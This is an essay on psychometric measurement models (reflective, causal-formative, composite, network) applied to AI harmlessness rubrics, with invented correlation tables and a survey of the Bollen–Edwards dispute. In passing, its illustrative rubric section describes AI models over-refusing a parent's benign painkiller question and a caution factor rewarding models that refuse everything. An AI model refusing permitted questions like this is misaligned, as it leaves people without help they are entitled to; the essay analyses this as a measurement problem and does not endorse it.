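# Reflective and formative measurement of helpfulness and harmlessness in AI

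## What reflective and formative models say about a value and its indicators

Reflective and formative measurement are two accounts of how scores relate to the property they stand for. Both come from psychometrics, the study of how to measure attributes that nobody can observe directly, such as abilities and traits. In a reflective model, the property causes the scores. For example, a person's extraversion leads them to enjoy talking to strangers and go to many parties. In a formative model, the scores make up the property, as when income, education and occupational prestige together make up socioeconomic status.

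The distinction matters for artificial intelligence because developers score AI systems against rubrics, which assign points to specific behaviors, and give the total a name such as "helpfulness" or "harmlessness". The name can refer to a disposition, a lasting tendency to behave in a certain way across situations that causes each of the scored behaviors, or only to the behaviors on the list. Someone who mistakes a list for a disposition will expect good behavior in situations the rubric never covered. They may also drop an item because it doesn't correlate with the rest, even though it was part of what the public asked for.

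### From a value statement to scored items

Suppose a public consultation endorses the sentence "the AI should not cause harm". Evaluators cannot score a response against that sentence alone. Someone first has to decide what counts as harm, and to whom, then choose observable behaviors and write each one as an item with a scoring rule, such as one point for refusing to explain how to poison a person.

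Some consultations have partly done this. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), researchers collected statements and votes from members of the public and trained a language model on principles drawn from them. They acknowledge making subjective decisions when turning free-text statements into formatted principles. They also note the difficulty of operationalizing latent constructs, or turning unobservable ideas into something one can score, and leave better methods to future work. OpenAI's 2025 collective alignment study involved the public more directly in scoring by having participants rank four candidate responses to each prompt, score ready-made rubric items and write their own. In a follow-up, OpenAI asked participants to rate six criteria that a response could meet, each from −10 to 10. The sign shows whether the participant means "do this" or "avoid this", and the size shows how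 much they care.

A rubric's author learns from such ratings what people want and how strongly. But the ratings don't measure how AI systems behave, so they can't show whether a system that meets one criterion will tend to meet the others.

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic defined an AI system as aligned if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless". They chose these words because they were "simple and memorable" and seemed to capture most of what people want from such a system. Their notes under "harmless" cover rather different things. The assistant should not offend or discriminate, should politely refuse to aid in dangerous acts, should recognize disguised requests for such aid, and should take care with sensitive or consequential advice. They add that judgments of harm vary across people, cultures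 and contexts, and that all three criteria are "at least somewhat subjective".

Four months later, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) kept the three words as a pragmatic definition and mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2025) quotes that decision as a sign of a wider reluctance to define the words firmly, and argues that the vagueness spread through later work.

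So the terms initially had no measurement model, meaning a statement of how the property relates to the scored behaviors. Askell and colleagues hinted at both kinds of model. They found that a long prompt with no examples of refusal still led language models to avoid many harmful behaviors, and they credited the "personality" that the prompt had given the models, as if describing a disposition. They also wrote that an assistant can fail to be helpful, honest and harmless in many ways, and that a broad definition helps measurement because it encourages examiners to pose many kinds of challenge, which sounds more like an open list.

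In psychometrics, a *construct* is the property that a score should stand for, here harmlessness. An *indicator* is an observed score used to measure or define a construct, and each item in a rubric supplies one. A *latent variable* is an unobserved variable that researchers infer from indicators through a statistical model. The textbook chapter *Constructs* gives the example of a clinician who cannot see a patient's level of depression but can record low mood, low energy and poor sleep.

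*Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* (Kruasom, 2026) separates three decisions that rubric writers can easily confuse. A conceptual definition sets out what the construct means and what it excludes. Operationalization picks the observations that represent it. A measurement hypothesis states how the construct and the observations relate, and unlike a definition, it can turn out to be false. Rubric writers who start from "the AI should not cause harm" have to define harmlessness and pick items to represent it, at least roughly, but they can finish the rubric without stating how harmlessness and the items relate.

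### The reflective model

The classic example of a reflective model is a set of thermometers. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) describes several mediocre thermometers read at different times or places. Their readings rise and fall together. Factor analysis, which accounts for correlations among many scores with a few unobserved variables, will extract a single factor from the readings. That factor is temperature, a physical quantity that causes every reading.

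The reflective model has one equation for each indicator:

xᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ

The score on item i equals the latent variable η (eta) times a loading λᵢ (lambda), plus an error εᵢ (epsilon) specific to that item. The loading is how strongly the item depends on the latent variable. With thermometers, η is the temperature, λᵢ is the sensitivity of thermometer i, and εᵢ is that thermometer's own error. With harmlessness, η would be a disposition inside the AI model. The score x₁ might be the share of weapons requests that the AI model refuses, and ε₁ would be the effect of anything that influences only weapons refusals, such as a batch of training examples about firearms.

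The equation has a consequence for correlations that takes only a few lines to derive. *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation* sets out the usual standardized form, in which every indicator has mean 0 and variance 1, the errors are independent of η, and the loadings are not zero. Suppose also that the errors are independent of one another and that η has variance 1. The covariance of two indicators is then

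Cov(xᵢ, xⱼ) = Cov(λᵢη + εᵢ, λⱼη + εⱼ) = λᵢλⱼVar(η) + λᵢCov(η, εⱼ) + λⱼCov(εᵢ, η) + Cov(εᵢ, εⱼ)

The last three terms are zero by assumption and Var(η) is 1, so the covariance is λᵢλⱼ. This is also the correlation, since both indicators have variance 1. Two items with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 must correlate at 0.72. A poor item with a loading of 0.2 will still correlate at 0.18 with an item whose loading is 0.9. If all the loadings are positive, every pair of items correlates positively.

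The same assumptions imply what psychometricians call local independence. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* explains that the items are uncorrelated among cases with the same value of η, because this common cause is the only source of their correlation. For example, ten thermometers in a room at a constant 20 degrees will disagree slightly, but without any pattern.

Correlations among indicators do not establish that the indicators have a common cause. A common cause does produce correlations, but Kruasom lists shared wording, a shared method and a shared environment among the other possible sources. If one careless factory made all ten thermometers, they might well show the same wrong reading.

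### Two formative models

A formative model turns the equation around, so that the indicators stand on the right-hand side and determine the construct. The name covers two models that look nearly alike on paper. One is the causal-formative model:

η = Σ γᵢxᵢ + ζ

The latent variable equals the sum of the indicators xᵢ, each multiplied by a coefficient γᵢ (gamma), plus a disturbance ζ (zeta). Bollen and Bauldry (2011), in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, illustrate this with survey data on perceived health. A hospital stay plausibly makes people feel less healthy, but feeling less healthy does not necessarily put them in hospital. The coefficient γᵢ is the expected change in perceived health from a one-unit change in xᵢ when the other indicators stay constant. The disturbance ζ covers every other influence on perceived health. By including it, the researcher admits that the list of medical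 events is incomplete and treats perceived health as distinct from that list.

An AI version of this model needs a property that the scored behaviors cause and that exists apart from them. One candidate is how safe people are in practice when they use an AI system. Refusing to help with fraud raises their safety, and leaking private data lowers it. ζ covers all the behaviors that the rubric omits.

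The other formative model is the composite:

C = Σ wᵢxᵢ

The composite C is the sum of the indicators, each multiplied by a weight wᵢ, with no error term. Edwards (2011), in *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement*, observes that dropping the residual ζ from a formative model leaves exactly this, a weighted combination of the measures. The coefficients also differ in meaning. For Bollen and Bauldry, γᵢ represents a causal effect, and it should stay the same (apart from sampling error and changes of scale) whichever consequence of the latent variable a researcher studies. A weight wᵢ does not represent a causal effect, and a researcher can fix it in advance or tune it to a particular purpose. *Formative Constructs as Tailored Aggregates* illustrates the difference between causes and definitions with two examples. Time since the last meal causes hunger, whereas births, deaths and migration are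 what population change consists of, not its causes.

The Apgar score of newborns is a composite in everyday use. Virginia Apgar proposed it in 1952 as a quick way to judge a baby's condition and need for help with breathing. *The Apgar Score and Infant Mortality* describes how the examiner gives 0, 1 or 2 points each for heart rate, respiratory effort, muscle tone, reflex irritability and color. The score is the sum of these points, so every weight is 1, and a total of 7 or more suggests a good to excellent condition. A baby with two points each for heart rate and breathing, one each for tone and reflexes and none for color has a score of 6. A baby with two points for heart rate and one for everything else also has a score of 6, so the two babies are equal by the definition of the score even though they differ.

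Formative indicators need not correlate, because η (or C) is not part of any of them. In the reflective derivation, the product λᵢλⱼ appeared because η was part of both xᵢ and xⱼ. The equations of a formative model don't specify where the indicators come from, so the model takes their correlations as given. These can be positive, negative or zero, and the sum is still defined.

Formative indicators may still correlate. *The Apgar score and race*, a history of the color sign, reports that Apgar saw color as a delayed sign of breathing and heart rate. A blue baby had usually been short of oxygen for some time, so the signs were often poor together. They were also informative when they differed, because poor color with strong breathing and a good heart rate meant that the baby was recovering. In data on 2,093 newborns, most selected for being very premature or in difficulty at birth, *Assessing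 the postnatal condition* found that heart rate, muscle tone, reflexes and breathing quality correlated at 0.44 to 0.52 with the extent of resuscitation at five minutes, but skin color showed no such correlation. That result might be a reason to give color less weight if the aim is to predict resuscitation, but the sum would still be a composite.

A shortage of oxygen may well lower several Apgar signs at once, which looks reflective. The total is still a composite because it is calculated by adding points, and what causes the signs is a separate question with its own evidence. *Judging the Neonatal Abstinence Syndrome Assessment Tools to Guide Future Tool Development* (Westgate and Gomez-Pomar, 2017) discusses a case where these two questions are even easier to confuse. Newborns whose mothers took opioids can go through withdrawal, and nurses score symptoms such as crying, convulsions and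 mottled skin. Westgate and Gomez-Pomar treat severity as built up from the symptoms, with more weight on the ones that matter more, even though withdrawal causes the symptoms, which would suggest a reflective model. They do so because the symptoms vary a great deal between infants and do not all correlate well, and because clinicians want to know how severe the case is and whether it needs drugs.

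A composite has no error term only in the sense that the addition is exact. Doctors disagreed about the color of the same baby, and such disagreement affects the total, as it does when two graders using a rubric disagree about whether a response was a refusal. The composite can also add up the wrong things. Kruasom notes that the rule for constructing a score does not establish that the score means what its name suggests. Some psychometricians, including Edwards, go further and deny that formative models measure anything.

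### Across responses or across AI models

Every correlation has a unit of analysis, which is what each row of the data table represents. For a rubric, each row might be a different response from the same AI model, or a different AI model with its average score on every item. The correlation between two items in one table implies nothing about their correlation in the other.

Two indicators can be negatively correlated within each AI model but positively correlated across AI models. Suppose graders score each response from 0 to 10 on withholding dangerous detail and on explaining the risk. Three responses from AI model A score (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1). Model B's responses score (4, 6), (5, 5) and (6, 4), and model C's score (7, 9), (8, 8) and (9, 7). Within each AI model the correlation is −1, perhaps because a fuller explanation of the risk gives away more detail. The averages are (2, 2),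 (5, 5) and (8, 8), so across AI models the correlation is +1, perhaps because developers who train for safety train for both.

The same problem arises in psychological research on people. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* warns that patterns in how people differ from one another may not hold within one person over time. In a well-known example from Van der Maas and colleagues, a single factor can describe how people differ on intelligence tests even if the brain has no single module for general intelligence.

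*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined rough numerical estimates by 15 small models. Across questions, the errors of two answers from the same model correlated at about 0.91, because the model usually made a similar error each time it answered the same question. After the researchers subtracted the average error for each question and run, the correlation was between −0.010 and +0.032, depending on the model. Both figures are correct, but the high one reflects which questions are hard for a model, while the low one reflects chance variation between its attempts.

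The level of analysis can also make an association harder to see. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared a questionnaire given to 25 language models with human ratings of the models' behavior. For verbosity, the questionnaire and ratings had an average correlation of 0.22 when models were compared within each of 20 prompts, and this average was reliably above zero. When each model's ratings were first averaged over the prompts, the interval around the correlation included zero. The paper concludes that averaging weakened a real association. With only 25 models, however, the interval was already wide, so the two results may conflict less than they seem to.

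A person can usually answer every question on a questionnaire, but a single AI response often cannot be scored on every item in a rubric. For example, a response to a request for weapons instructions usually offers no occasion to protect a third party's medical records. If each item needs its own prompt, the rows of the data table cannot be single responses. They have to be units that can receive a score on every item, such as AI models, checkpoints saved during training, or one AI model under many different system prompts (the standing instructions that a developer gives it). The right unit depends on the claim being tested, so the rows should be AI models if the claim is that some AI models are more harmless than others. A table of differences between AI models gives only indirect support for a claim about a disposition inside one AI model, because that claim concerns which behaviors change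 together when that model changes.

### A five-item harmlessness rubric

An invented rubric can illustrate these distinctions with numbers. It has five items, and each row of the data represents one AI model. A higher score on any item means more of the behavior that item asks for.

1. The AI model refuses to help build a weapon.
2. It refuses to help commit fraud.
3. It refuses to help poison someone.
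4. It answers a benign health question that sounds dangerous, such as how much of a common painkiller is too much for a child.
5. It protects a third party's private data.

The correlations are also invented, and for simplicity every item has a variance of 1.

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Refuses weapons help | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2. Refuses fraud help | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0 |
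| 3. Refuses poisoning help | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 4. Answers benign health question | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 5. Protects private data | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In this invented population, AI models that refuse one kind of dangerous request tend to refuse the others. They also tend to refuse the parent's harmless question about painkillers because it resembles a harmful one, which is called over-refusal. How well a model guards private data is unrelated to either tendency. Yet all five items arguably follow from "the AI should not cause harm". A parent who gets no answer about an overdose can come to harm, and so can a stranger whose medical records appear in someone else's chat.

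## Whether formative indicators measure anything: the psychometric dispute

A psychologist following the traditional rules of test construction would probably remove the last two of these five items. Under those rules, indicators of one construct should correlate, and measures with correlations near zero measure different things.

Bollen and Lennox (1991) examined five such rules and argued that none holds without qualification until the researcher has stated a measurement model. The rule about correlations suits reflective models but has no basis in causal-formative ones. Bollen and Bauldry give the example of social interaction, measured by time spent with friends, family, strangers and coworkers. Someone who spends many hours with coworkers may have fewer left for family, but time with either counts as social interaction.

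Another of the five rules is that an indicator should correlate more strongly with indicators of its own construct than with indicators of a different one. This can fail even in a reflective model. Two harmlessness indicators with loadings of 0.9 and 0.3 correlate at 0.27. If harmlessness and helpfulness correlate at 0.6, a helpfulness indicator with a loading of 0.9 correlates with the first harmlessness indicator at 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 0.49.

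In 1964 the sociologist H. M. Blalock described indicators that cause their construct, but the idea spread quickly only after Bollen and Lennox's paper. Researchers in marketing and management proposed formative measures of leadership, trust, job satisfaction and many other constructs. Critics then began to argue that such measures don't measure anything.

### Identification and the choice of outcomes

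The main technical objection concerns identification. A model is identified if the data could, in principle, determine a single value for each unknown. The three refusal items all correlate at 0.8. In a reflective model, each correlation is the product of two loadings, so there are three equations for the three unknown loadings. Solving them gives λ₁² = r₁₂r₁₃/r₂₃ = 0.8, so λ₁ is about 0.89, as are the other two loadings.

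In a causal-formative model, the same three items have three variances and three covariances. The model treats all six as given, so no information is left to estimate γ₁, γ₂, γ₃ and the variance of the disturbance ζ. Adding items doesn't help, because the model treats their variances and covariances as given too.

The researcher therefore has to add outcomes, meaning variables that the construct affects. Bollen and Bauldry explain that with a single outcome, such as an overall safety rating, regressing the rating on the items estimates the γs but can't separate ζ, the omitted causes of the construct, from error in the rating. They add that two outcomes with unrelated errors are enough to identify all the parameters.

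The construct in such an analysis is the combination of indicators that best predicts the chosen outcome, so its meaning depends on that outcome as much as on the indicators. The sociologist David Heise pointed this out in 1972, in a passage quoted by Edwards in *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement*.

To see how much this matters, suppose an evaluator wants to estimate the five-item rubric's weights from data and has two outcomes for each AI model: how rarely users complain about it and how harmless a panel of experts rates it. All variables have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the items correlate as in the earlier table. The correlations with the outcomes are again invented, and the weights are the regression coefficients that follow from them.

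| Item | Correlation with few complaints | Weight for few complaints | Correlation with expert rating | Weight for expert rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Refuses weapons help | −0.3 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.3 |
| 2. Refuses fraud help | −0.3 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.3 |
| 3. Refuses poisoning help | −0.3 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.3 |
| 4. Answers benign health question | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.25 | 0.2 |
| 5. Protects private data | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

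In this example, users complain about unanswered questions and leaked data. Refusals of dangerous requests correlate with complaints only because AI models that refuse dangerous requests also tend to refuse harmless ones, so refusals of dangerous requests have zero weight. The experts mostly care about the dangerous requests.

The evaluator could call either weighted sum "harmlessness", but the two sums correlate at about −0.13. An AI model might be one standard deviation above average on all three refusals, one below average on the health question, and average on privacy. It would score −0.6 on the first sum and +0.7 on the second. A model with the opposite profile would score +0.6 and −0.7, so the two sums rank these models in opposite orders.

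In *Reconsidering Formative Measurement*, Howell, Breivik and Wilcox (2007) centered their case on *interpretational confounding*, a term that goes back to Ronald Burt in 1976. It occurs when the estimated construct has a different meaning from the one the researcher gave it before the analysis. Howell and colleagues concluded that formative measurement is not an equally attractive alternative to reflective measurement, and that researchers should choose reflective measures whenever they can. Keith Markus and Denny Borsboom later gave an example from social science, quoted in *Formative Constructs as Tailored Aggregates*. One researcher weights income, education and similar indicators to predict life expectancy, and another weights the same indicators to predict happiness. Both call the result socioeconomic status, though the two composites may have little in common.

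AI evaluation has a version of this problem even before anyone estimates weights. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) lists methods for scoring "harmfulness" that range from searching a response for stock refusal phrases to judging how clear, detailed and accurate its harmful content is.

If Howell and colleagues are right, anyone who calls an AI model harmless based on indicator weights estimated from data also has to name the outcome used to estimate them. The same model can be harmless when the outcome is complaints but not when it is expert ratings, and there is no further fact about which of these is its real harmlessness.

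### Bollen's reply

Bollen (2007), in *Interpretational Confounding Is Due to Misspecification, Not to Type of Indicator*, answered that the confounding comes from a wrong model. If one latent variable carries the effects of all the indicators, changing the outcome will not change the latent variable's meaning.

The algebra supports him. Suppose outcome k depends on the construct as yₖ = βₖη + εₖ, where βₖ is the strength of that effect. Substituting the causal-formative equation for η gives

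yₖ = βₖγ₁x₁ + βₖγ₂x₂ + … + βₖζ + εₖ

The regression weight of item i for outcome k is therefore βₖγᵢ. Changing the outcome changes only β, which multiplies every item's weight, so the weights for any two outcomes must be proportional. If the expert weights in the table are right and complaints respond half as strongly to harmlessness, the complaint weights must be 0.15 for each refusal and 0.1 for each of the other two items. The actual weights are 0 for each refusal and 0.6 and 0.4 for the other two. Bollen would conclude that no single latent variable mediates between these five items and these two outcomes, and that the evaluator was wrong to include one.

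Bainter and Bollen (2014), in *Interpretational Confounding or Confounded Interpretations of Causal Indicators?*, supported the reply with a simulation in which the coefficients of causal indicators stayed stable across correctly specified models. Simulated data can confirm the algebra but can't show how often real constructs behave this way.

Bollen and Bauldry tested their model of perceived health on answers from 483 Americans in a 1991 survey. The causal indicators are a doctor's visit and two indicators of hospital stays or disability, and the outcomes are people's ratings of their health and their satisfaction with it. The model fitted the data well (chi-square 1.66 on 2 degrees of freedom, p = 0.44). A model with all five variables as reflective indicators fitted badly, and so did one with a composite in place of the latent variable. This is modest support because, with only two degrees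 of freedom, the test had little chance of rejecting the model, and one of the three causal indicators had no significant effect. Bollen and Bauldry also caution that other models might fit equally well.

They also suggest that the two sides disagreed because each was right about a different kind of indicator. Howell and colleagues were describing composites, whose weights may change with the outcome, and Bollen was describing causal indicators, whose coefficients should not change.

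That seems correct, but defenders of causal-formative measurement then have to show that all the consequences of harmlessness respond to the five behaviors in the same proportions. This is a lot to expect of complaints and expert ratings, or of poisonings and privacy lawsuits. An evaluator with only one outcome can't test it at all, and Bollen agrees that misspecification can go undetected in a model without enough information. Franke, Preacher and Rigdon (2008) likewise concluded that nobody can justify calling a construct formative without considering its outcomes.

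Bollen and Diamantopoulos returned to the subject in 2017 with *In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators*, which replies to seven common criticisms. They trace much of the criticism to a failure to separate causal-formative indicators from composites. They also argue that critics present problems common to all indicators, including interpretational confounding, as if only formative ones had them. They subtitled the paper "A Minority Report", and *The Fallacy of the Theoretical Meaning of Formative Constructs* also lists them as exceptions in a literature that now mostly rejects formative measurement.

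A reflective factor can also change meaning when its indicators change. A factor estimated from the three refusal items looks like a tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Suppose the evaluator adds six items that record whether the AI model refuses harmless questions about medicines, knives and locks, and these correlate with one another more strongly than the first three do. The estimated factor will shift toward general caution, though the evaluator may still call it harmlessness, and an AI model that refuses everything will score highest. Howell and colleagues knew that reflective measures can have this problem and claimed only that it is especially relevant to formative ones. The remaining disagreement is about degree. Evaluators can detect a bad fit in a reflective model with at least four indicators without any outside variable, whereas they need outcomes to estimate a causal-formative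 model at all.

For Bollen, then, "this model is harmless" can describe something real that the scored behaviors cause, such as how safe people are when they use the AI model. The speaker has to believe that this state exists apart from the behaviors and that they lead to the consequences of harmlessness only through it. If the speaker means only the set of behaviors, harmlessness is a composite, and Bollen's defense doesn't apply to it.

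### Edwards's wider case

Edwards rejects formative measurement on six grounds, including identification and ambiguity. To illustrate the ambiguity, he imagines a survey question that asks for a single rating of an employee's task performance, dedication and help to colleagues. Any trained survey designer would split it into three questions, because a rating of 6 could mean many things. But adding up the three answers brings the ambiguity back. By the same argument, a total harmlessness score is no clearer than the answer to a single question about whether an AI model refuses dangerous requests, answers harmless ones and guards private data.

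One reply is that usable measures often combine unlike things. *Formative Constructs as Tailored Aggregates* gives inflation as an example. The price of bread and the price of rent are different, and there are disputes about how to weight them, but statisticians have a reason to combine them, which is to represent what most people buy. Edwards's argument is stronger against totals that lack such a reason.

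Measurement error is a more practical problem. Formative models have no error terms for their indicators, so they treat each recorded score as exactly right. Suppose half the variance in the privacy scores from an LLM judge, a language model that grades responses, is noise. The weight for privacy in the complaints example would then fall from 0.4 to 0.2, because the privacy item (item 5) doesn't correlate with the other items and the noise doubles the variance of its scores. Privacy would look half as important to users as it is because the judge is bad at recognizing it.

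Edwards also questions whether formative indicators can be causes. First, a cause has to be distinct from its effect. If refusing to help build a weapon is part of what harmlessness means, the refusal can't cause harmlessness. Second, even where a cause exists, the score is not that cause. A person's income may raise their social standing, but writing the number on a survey form does not. Bollen and Bauldry can accept the first point, since they already separate composites from causal indicators. The second applies to how many researchers talk about formative indicators, and the remedy is to distinguish each behavior from its score.

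Edwards proposes replacing each formative measure with a separate construct, measured reflectively. In the rubric, "protects private data" would become a latent variable with, say, fifty prompts as its indicators, some about medical records and others about addresses or passwords. An error on one prompt would then matter little. The five behaviors, not their scores, would cause overall harmlessness. Overall harmlessness would also have its own indicators, just as general job satisfaction can have "In general, I am satisfied with my job" alongside questions about pay and coworkers. For an AI model, these indicators might be experts' overall ratings after a month of use.

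Edwards's proposal is closer to Bollen's position than his paper's title suggests. At the upper level of the model, arrows still run from the five behaviors to harmlessness, and Edwards acknowledges that the model still needs at least two reflective measures or outcomes to be identified. He no longer assumes that scores are free of error, and he requires the overall construct to be measured directly. Both changes are improvements, but neither guarantees that the five behaviors affect every outcome in the same proportions.

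If a construct is nothing more than a combination of its parts, Edwards instead advises researchers to drop it from the analysis and examine the parts jointly. "This model is harmless" would then be a convenient label for five findings, and an evaluator should report all five. Some evaluations of AI systems already take a similar approach. *SHARP* (2026), for example, treats social harm as multidimensional and estimates each dimension separately.

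### Realism about latent variables

Edwards's case rests on the view that every measurement procedure assumes an attribute that exists in the world and helps to determine the score. He cites the psychometrician Denny Borsboom, who argued for this view in 2005. *Formative Constructs as Tailored Aggregates* quotes Borsboom's summary, "The direction goes from the world to our instruments", and adds that metrologists, who study measurement in the physical sciences, describe thermometers in the same way.

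On this realist view, "this model is harmless" is true or false whether or not anyone has written a rubric. The claim refers to a property of the model, presumably in its trained weights, that leads it to refuse the poisoner and answer the parent. A rubric measures harmlessness only if differences in that property cause differences in the scores. If no such property exists, a committee can't create it by agreeing on five items, and the rubric doesn't measure harmlessness, though it may still be useful.

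Realism does not imply that every set of items has a common cause. Borsboom is also one of the six signatories of *Avoiding measurement dogma* (Rigdon, Preacher and colleagues, 2011), which objects to treating either the reflective or the formative model as a default. They point out that anyone who knows the true reading of one perfectly reflective thermometer doesn't need to look at another. But a clinician who knows exactly how well a patient sleeps would still want to ask about plans for suicide. The two symptoms correlate, but they aren't interchangeable in the way the reflective model assumes. Similarly, someone who knows exactly how often an AI model refuses to help with fraud would still want to know whether it leaks medical records.

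Rigdon and colleagues are equally dissatisfied with formative measurement. In their view, income, education and housing don't make socioeconomic status a real entity, and treating it as one hides what each variable does separately. They cite a series of studies in which many specific variables gave better predictions and understanding than a few broad ones. They add that researchers who see only two options can respond to a failed reflective model only by declaring the construct formative.

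### Alternatives to both models

VanderWeele (2020), in *Constructed measures and causal inference*, argues that the usual case for a latent variable is incomplete, because a factor can fully account for the correlations among indicators without being what affects anything else. He calls a model *basic* if it covers only how the indicators relate to the latent variable, and *structural* if it also claims that the indicators are related to outcomes only through that variable. The three refusal items, for example, may well share a factor, but whether an AI model contributes to a poisoning surely depends on what it does when someone asks about poison. Its record on fraud is relevant only as evidence of what it would do then.

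VanderWeele's main evidence is a study of 76,362 nurses by Chang and colleagues, which measured social integration by adding up scores for marriage, close friends, community groups and attendance at religious services. The most integrated quarter had a 21% lower rate of coronary heart disease than the least integrated. When the indicators were analyzed separately, attending services more than once a week was associated with an 18% lower rate, and the others showed no clear association. Indicators also differ in the Satisfaction with Life Scale, which psychologists usually treat as reflective. Four of its five statements are associated with mortality, but the one about changing almost nothing if one lived again is not. These results may be confounded, as VanderWeele notes for social integration, but differences this large are hard to reconcile with a single variable accounting for all the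 associations.

He concludes that every measure is both reflective, because a complex reality with many dimensions produces the indicators, and formative, because researchers then combine those indicators into a score. The mistake in the formative model is to suppose that a function of the indicators makes up the underlying reality, and the mistake in the reflective model is to suppose that this reality has only one dimension.

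VanderWeele does give a meaning to differences in total scores. Suppose each item in the rubric is worth one point, and an evaluator finds that AI models scoring 4 receive fewer complaints than those scoring 3. If nothing confounds the comparison, it is equivalent to a hypothetical experiment in which some users receive a randomly chosen model from the first group and others receive one from the second. The result depends on which items the models in each group fail, so it could change when developers release new models, even if every total stays the same.

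"This model is harmless" is therefore shorthand for a profile, and two AI models with the same total may have different effects. VanderWeele objects less to totals when the score is itself the outcome of interest and isn't used to predict something else. Averaging the items is then reasonable if the people using the score value them equally. This matters for a publicly endorsed rubric because a member of the public who asks for privacy usually wants privacy itself, not a way to predict complaints.

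Network models go further and remove the latent variable. In these models, indicators correlate because they cause one another, and a name such as "depression" is a label for the whole system. *Modeling Psychological Attributes in Psychology* gives the example of insomnia causing fatigue, which causes a loss of interest. The causes can also form a loop. *Unpacking Constructs*, on stress in war, describes how sickness reduces income, which makes food and care harder to afford, which worsens the sickness. *Psychological Network of Stress, Coping and Social Support in an Aboriginal Population* traces the approach to work by Van der Maas and colleagues in 2006, who explained the correlations among different mental abilities by mutual reinforcement instead of a general intelligence.

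*Modeling Psychological Attributes in Psychology* also replies that a network researcher has to decide which behaviors belong in the network for depression, and that this choice assumes the behaviors have something in common. Describing the links between the behaviors doesn't explain why they all belong to depression.

A network reading of "this model is harmless" would mean that certain behaviors in the model support one another, though it's less clear how they could. When an evaluator gives a fixed model each prompt in a fresh conversation, one answer can't influence the next. Earlier answers can influence later ones within a single conversation, because a model that has refused twice has those refusals in its context when the third request arrives. They can also do so through training, if developers train a new version on an earlier version's answers. The network account may therefore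 suit some AI data, but it doesn't carry over automatically from human patients, because a patient who sleeps badly on Monday is still the same person on Tuesday and can feel tired as a result.

*Formative Constructs as Tailored Aggregates* keeps the composite but accepts the critics' main finding, that its weights change with the outcome it is used to predict. The paper compares a formative construct with adaptedness in biology, or how well an organism fits its environment. For a flying lemur, this combines gliding membranes, night vision and camouflage. It is natural to weight such different traits by how well each predicts survival. Weighting them by how well they predict reproduction should give different results, because that is a different question. The instability that worried Howell and colleagues is therefore desirable, provided the researcher chooses one criterion and names it.

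The drawback is that the construct can no longer serve as a cause. The paper illustrates this with total cholesterol, which adds two components, HDL and LDL, that affect heart disease differently. Nobody can predict the effect of a ten-point rise in the total without knowing which component rose. Similarly, a developer who reports that a new AI model gained one point in harmlessness hasn't told users what to expect. On this account, "this model is harmless" summarizes expected results by a stated criterion, such as "given these five behaviors, experts would be expected to rate it as causing little harm".

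The proposal works only if there is a sensible criterion. The paper doubts that socioeconomic status has one, and harmlessness may not have one either, since complaints and expert ratings are poor substitutes for harm. The paper also dismisses weights fixed by convention as arbitrary. That criticism is weaker when the weights come from a public consultation, because participants can have reasons for caring about privacy twice as much as fraud even if privacy predicts nothing. Fixing the weights in advance also keeps their meaning from shifting, because no outcome is needed to estimate them. The rubric then expresses what the participants value and has to be defended on that basis.

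The most skeptical option is that a construct may be only a label for correlated phenomena with no unified cause. Brauer, Day and Graham (2026) call this a measurement fiction in *What Kind of Thing Is Your Construct*. They warn that reflective constructs, formative constructs and fictions can all produce good loadings, good fit and significant predictions, so the standard checks can't reliably tell them apart. Using self-control data from 30 countries, they tested whether supposedly interchangeable items identified the same individuals. The evidence ruled out a single reflective trait but could not separate a formative construct from a fiction.

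For harmlessness, the corresponding question is whether the same AI models do worst on every item. If one group does worst on the fraud item and another on the privacy item, "this model is harmless" does not refer to one trait. It could still refer to a composite, or people may just be using one word for several things. Brauer and colleagues could not tell which from their data, and more data may not help when people define the composite by decision. It counts as a composite only if someone can explain why these five behaviors belong in one total with these weights.

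## Deciding which model fits a value before collecting data

A rubric writer can work out much of that explanation before scoring any responses. In *Confusing Reflective & Formative Scales*, the marketing researcher Cheryl Jarvis gives the example of job satisfaction. A researcher who defines it as an overall positive attitude toward a job should measure it reflectively, with statements such as "I like my job", while one who defines it as a combination of attitudes toward pay, hours and coworkers should measure it formatively, with a statement about each. Jarvis advises researchers to choose between the models before they write a questionnaire, and never to base the choice on fit statistics. Choosing early also helps because a causal-formative model needs outcomes, and a researcher who forgot to measure any has to collect the data again.

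Chang, Franke and Lee (2016), in *Comparing reflective and formative measures*, worry that some scholars who use thought experiments to choose a model discount empirical evidence. They cite Edwards and Bagozzi's earlier argument that neither thought experiments nor statistics can definitively establish how a construct relates to a measure. A model chosen before collecting data is therefore a hypothesis that the scores may later contradict.

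### What "harmless" describes

The first step is to name what the score describes. "Harmless" can refer to a disposition of an AI model, to the quality of a single response, or to conformity with a standard that people endorsed. Askell and colleagues had something like a disposition in mind when they credited a prompt with giving language models a "personality". The scoring methods in *HarmMetric Eval* rate the text of one response. A public consultation produces a standard, and "harmless" then means that the AI model meets that standard.

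The last two are easy to confuse. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) study rubrics that apply across many prompts. Their main examples are published model specifications and constitutions. Such a rubric expresses a standard for the AI model's general behavior, but an LLM judge uses it to score one response to one prompt at a time.

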